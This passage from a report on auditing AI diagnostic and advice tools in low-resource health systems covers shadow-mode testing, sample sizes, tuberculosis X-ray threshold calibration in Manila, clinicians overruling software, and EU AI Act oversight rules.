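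3. Set the cut-off for alerts using local patients and the local capacity for testing.
4. Compare the results between groups of patients.
5. After launch, audit both the advice that clinicians accepted and the advice they rejected.

### Running the tool where nobody can see it

In shadow mode, clinicians don't see the tool's output, so it can't influence their diagnoses. This makes their agreement with the tool better evidence that it is right than agreement in ordinary records. The cheapest way to do this is to run the tool on old cases. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* describes a test in Yichang, China, where researchers ran software on the X-rays of 93,319 people and compared its output with the radiologists' original readings.

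| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 679 | 13,515 |
| Confirmed tuberculosis cases flagged, out of 273 | 70 | 229 |
| Share of flags that were tuberculosis | 10.3% | 1.7% |

The software found 159 more cases, but acting on its flags would have taken about 81 extra tests for each additional case. A health service that knows this before it starts using the software can decide whether it has enough tests or should raise the cut-off.

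Shadow mode on live patients raises an ethical problem, because the tool may detect an emergency while its alerts are hidden from the clinician. This happened at Penda, where a patient in the comparison group died after several hidden red alerts. A senior clinician could read the most serious hidden alerts each day and step in when a patient is in danger. Stepping in slightly distorts the comparison, but the clinic can record each intervention and allow for it.

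Shadow mode also can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice, so a tool that passes still needs checking after launch.

### Judging a sample

A laboratory test can confirm tuberculosis but cannot show whether an LLM's treatment plan was sensible. Local clinicians have to judge that, preferably after writing down their own plan for the case, so that they don't anchor on the tool's.

Reviewing only the cases where the tool and the clinician disagreed would save time but miss the errors they shared. Suppose they agreed in 800 of 1,000 shadow visits and disagreed in 200. Judges review 100 of the disagreements and find the tool wrong in 60, then review 50 of the agreements and find it wrong in five. Applied to all 1,000 visits, these rates give about 120 errors among the disagreements and 80 among the agreements, so the tool's accuracy is about 80%. Reviewing only the disagreements would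 have missed two-fifths of the tool's errors.

The judges also need to agree beforehand on what counts as harmful. Penda's quality team scored the first version of its tool from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Korom and colleagues report that 64 replies scored 5, 21 scored 4, 14 scored 3, and none scored lower. The later independent panel was probably stricter. Writing down examples of harmful advice and having two people judge some cases separately would expose such differences early.

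### How much can a small sample show?

A measured sensitivity is only an estimate, and its usual 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n],

where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of patients with confirmed disease.

| Confirmed cases | Margin around a measured sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points either way |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

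*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* enrolled 1,932 people, of whom 192 had confirmed tuberculosis. The AI's sensitivity was 87%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many tuberculosis cases.

A small audit can miss rare harms. If 1% of a tool's outputs were harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So an audit of 300 cases that finds no harmful outputs can't rule out a rate of about 1%. An audit of 100 cases with the same result, like Penda's, can't rule out a rate of about 3%. In a network that uses the tool for 1,000 patients a day, a 1% rate would mean ten harmful outputs a day.

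Comparing two groups of patients takes more cases still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of confirmed cases needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For sensitivities of 80% and 70%, this calculation gives 290 cases in each group. At 2% prevalence, finding them would mean testing 14,500 people in each group.

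Few small systems could do that, but larger gaps are much easier to detect. It takes about 80 cases per group to distinguish 80% from 60%, and about 36 to distinguish 80% from 50%. A small check will miss moderate unfairness, but it is still worth doing because it can catch a tool that fails badly for one group. In Maputo, 116 diagnoses were enough to show that the tuberculosis software did poorly in patients with advanced HIV, since the upper end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity was only 59%.

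### Setting a tuberculosis threshold in Manila

A health programme that uses X-ray software for tuberculosis has to choose the score above which people get a laboratory test. WHO (2021) conditionally recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation. Six products had met WHO's standards, according to an announcement reproduced by EATG (2025). WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15, and says people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment.

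Approval of a product does not determine which threshold to use. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that sensitivity and specificity can each range from 0 to 100% depending on the threshold. Tuberculosis typically affects under 5% of people in community screening but 10–20% of those who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, so a threshold that suits one setting may not suit the other.

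WHO's research programme on tropical diseases published a toolkit for choosing a threshold, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) call this the most rigorous approach but note that it requires a full research study. Their paper, *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes a cheaper method used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was screening people from a truck equipped with an X-ray machine.

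Before the software arrived, radiologists on site had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a laboratory test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and ranked the scores, which range from 0 to 100. The 224th highest score was 27, so with a threshold of 27, the same number of people would have been sent for a test. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

The truck could screen 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day, which is also about 35%. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold score to 28. Eight months later, test results showed that only 7 of 473 people with scores of 28 to 31 had tuberculosis, and the team raised the threshold again, to 32.

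The first step needs no confirmed cases, so almost any clinic with stored digital X-rays could copy it. But it matches only the number of people the radiologists referred. The software might choose different people, and if the radiologists referred too few, the software would too. The later test results show whether the threshold is sensible.

| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 |
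|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed more than a quarter of these cases. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 32 took about 15 extra tests for each extra case found, while lowering it from 32 to 28 took 57. How low to set it depends on what else the programme could do with the tests.

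Relying on accuracy figures from another country is risky. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* estimated a specificity of 84% at 90% sensitivity in Uganda. At the same sensitivity, pooled South African data cited in *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* gave a specificity of 44.9%, though the software, the patients and the methods of confirming disease all differed.

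### The people nobody tested

The Manila table leaves out most people who scored below 28, because they had a laboratory test only if they had symptoms. Some of them probably had tuberculosis, so the true number of missed cases is higher at every threshold.

In the Ugandan study, about 83% of the people screened scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not ask them for sputum. The manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would detect 79% of all tuberculosis cases if 0.1% of these people had the disease, but 66% if 0.3% did. A small clinic can't tell which rate is right by testing 300 low scorers, since it would expect to find one case at most. A national survey would have a better chance of doing so.

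Breaking results down by patient group can also show when separate thresholds won't help much. In Uganda, the score that corresponded to a 2% chance of tuberculosis was 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, who more often have other lung conditions. Yet using four thresholds, based on age and sex, raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. A busy clinic could reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify the extra work.

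The problem is more serious for patients with advanced HIV, because a lower threshold might find few of the tuberculosis cases that the software misses. Ruano Camps and colleagues suggest studying a lower threshold for these patients. But of the 58 patients with tuberculosis whom the software missed in their Maputo study, 43 had X-rays that it classed as normal, with scores typically below 0.1. Even a drastic cut in the threshold would therefore have caught only about 15 of the 58. Clinicians need to give these patients other tests whatever the software's score.

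A software update can also make a threshold out of date. Experts told the Manila team that version 7 of its software would need a lower threshold than version 6. A clinic could keep a few hundred local cases with known answers and run the tool on them again after every update. This would also work for a tool based on an LLM.

### When staff overrule the score

Innes, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, studied up to eight district facilities in Vietnam, where physicians and software both read 24,945 X-rays. The physicians decided who got a laboratory test, and they could ignore the software.

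| Who suspected tuberculosis | People tested | Tuberculosis confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and software | 1,337 | 387 (29%) |
| Physician only | 720 | 10 (1.4%) |
| Software only (2,105 X-rays) | 0 | Unknown |

The physicians used 720 tests to find ten cases that the software had not flagged, and tested none of the 2,105 people whom only the software had flagged. Some of those flags were surely wrong, and the physicians may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But if 5% of those people had tuberculosis, the facilities missed about 105 cases, compared with the 397 they found.

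Nobody can know, because the rejected flags produced no test results. Testing a random 200 of the 2,105 would have estimated the true figure to within about 3 percentage points if it was 5%. This would have taken less than a third as many tests as were done on the physicians' own suspicions.

Agreement improved over the nine months. The software flagged 47% of the cases that physicians suspected in the first quarter and 76% in the last, and confirmed tuberculosis rose from 858 to 2,112 cases per 100,000 X-rays. Innes and colleagues credit training. However, more facilities joined during the study, so the patients may also have changed, and there was no comparison group.

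Chinese township radiologists were similarly reluctant. *Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* reports that they accepted the software's result in only 30 of the 226 cases that it had flagged as suspected active tuberculosis and they had not.

An audit after launch should sample both accepted and rejected advice, and test some of those patients where a test exists. It should also include visits in which the tool gave no warning, because errors of omission can be found only there. A clinic that reviewed 20 cases of each kind every month would have 240 of each after a year.

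### Is a human decision-maker enough?

People who sell or approve these tools can respond to worries about errors by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision. This is a serious argument because the clinician can examine the patient, ask another question, find out what the pharmacy has in stock, and answer to the patient for a mistake. The researchers and innovators Wong interviewed considered human oversight indispensable, partly because local experts could catch the errors of models trained on data from richer countries. Field evidence gives this view some support, since Penda's officers rejected unsafe red alerts nearly twice as often as safe ones.

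But the same evidence shows that this safeguard often fails. Suppose clinicians receive 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them unsafe, and reject advice at the same rates as those officers (40% if it is unsafe, 22% if it is safe). They would reject 20 of the unsafe pieces, at least partly follow the other 30, and reject 209 safe ones. AHRQ notes more generally that this kind of oversight relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

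A clinician's review is better understood as a second test, with its own rates of missed errors and false alarms, which a health system can measure like the tool's. How well it works depends on what the clinician has to work with:

- **Time.** A Penda officer has 10 to 12 minutes for the whole visit, including any disagreement with the software.
- **Information that the tool lacks.** This could be a breathing count, a test result or a list of the tool's known weaknesses. Without it, the clinician is comparing one guess with another.
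- **Authority to act on a disagreement.** One member of staff in Manila told Carnimeo and colleagues that they wanted the power "to have the patient tested" when the score was below the threshold but the X-ray looked suspicious.

An Indian community health worker with a chatbot, no diagnostic test and a supervisor who takes two days to reply has very few ways to check the chatbot's advice. Making her responsible for the final decision would mean blaming her for errors she had little chance of catching.

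Even a well-equipped clinician sees only one patient at a time, so the Vietnamese physicians could not have noticed from their own cases that their separate suspicions were right only 1.4% of the time. Somebody has to review the pooled results and have the authority to change the threshold or switch the tool off.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Companies must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The system must also enable these people to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

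This rule does not yet apply to medical tools. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices fall into the later group, a year after the original date, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. This should help in comparing patient groups.

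Making clinicians aware of automation bias seems to be a weak remedy, since trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies supplying AI and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier that puts a warning in the manual still can't shorten the queue at a clinic. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for a diagnosis.

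Outside Europe, WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models in health warns of automation bias and recommends independent audits after release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The guidance is not binding. The 2023 ethical guidelines for AI in health care from India's medical research council call for human oversight.

Data-protection laws in Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa restrict significant decisions based solely on automated processing. With a decision-support tool, a clinician makes the decision, so these restrictions probably do not apply, even if the clinician accepts every suggestion.

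Research can face closer scrutiny than routine use. Penda's study of version 2 had approval from Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and a research ethics committee. A clinic that subscribes to a similar tool outside a study may not have to produce comparable evidence about its own patients.

### Who pays for local checks?

So far, outsiders have paid for much of this work. MSF funded the Manila study, and the project bought two more laboratory machines and hired two technicians to keep up with the referrals. USAID, the American aid agency, funded the Vietnamese project and helped the Maputo clinic install its X-ray machine and software. USAID closed in 2025, so neither country can count on it to fund the next check. OpenAI funded the study of its own model at Penda.

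A health system can afford some of these steps without a donor. Having two doctors each judge 300 outputs would cost about $5,500 at the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda and colleagues paid doctors in Rwanda. Ranking a few hundred stored X-rays takes mainly staff time and access to the software. Finding confirmed cases is more expensive, because getting 290 in each of two groups could take tens of thousands of laboratory tests. A national programme should do this, since it can pool results from many clinics, provided it also checks that the clinics are similar enough to combine.

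A ministry could also require the seller to pay for the check as a condition of purchase. The seller would have an interest in a good result, so local staff would need to choose the cases, keep the data and publish what they find. The contract would also need to cover repeat checks, since the seller can change the model after the first one.
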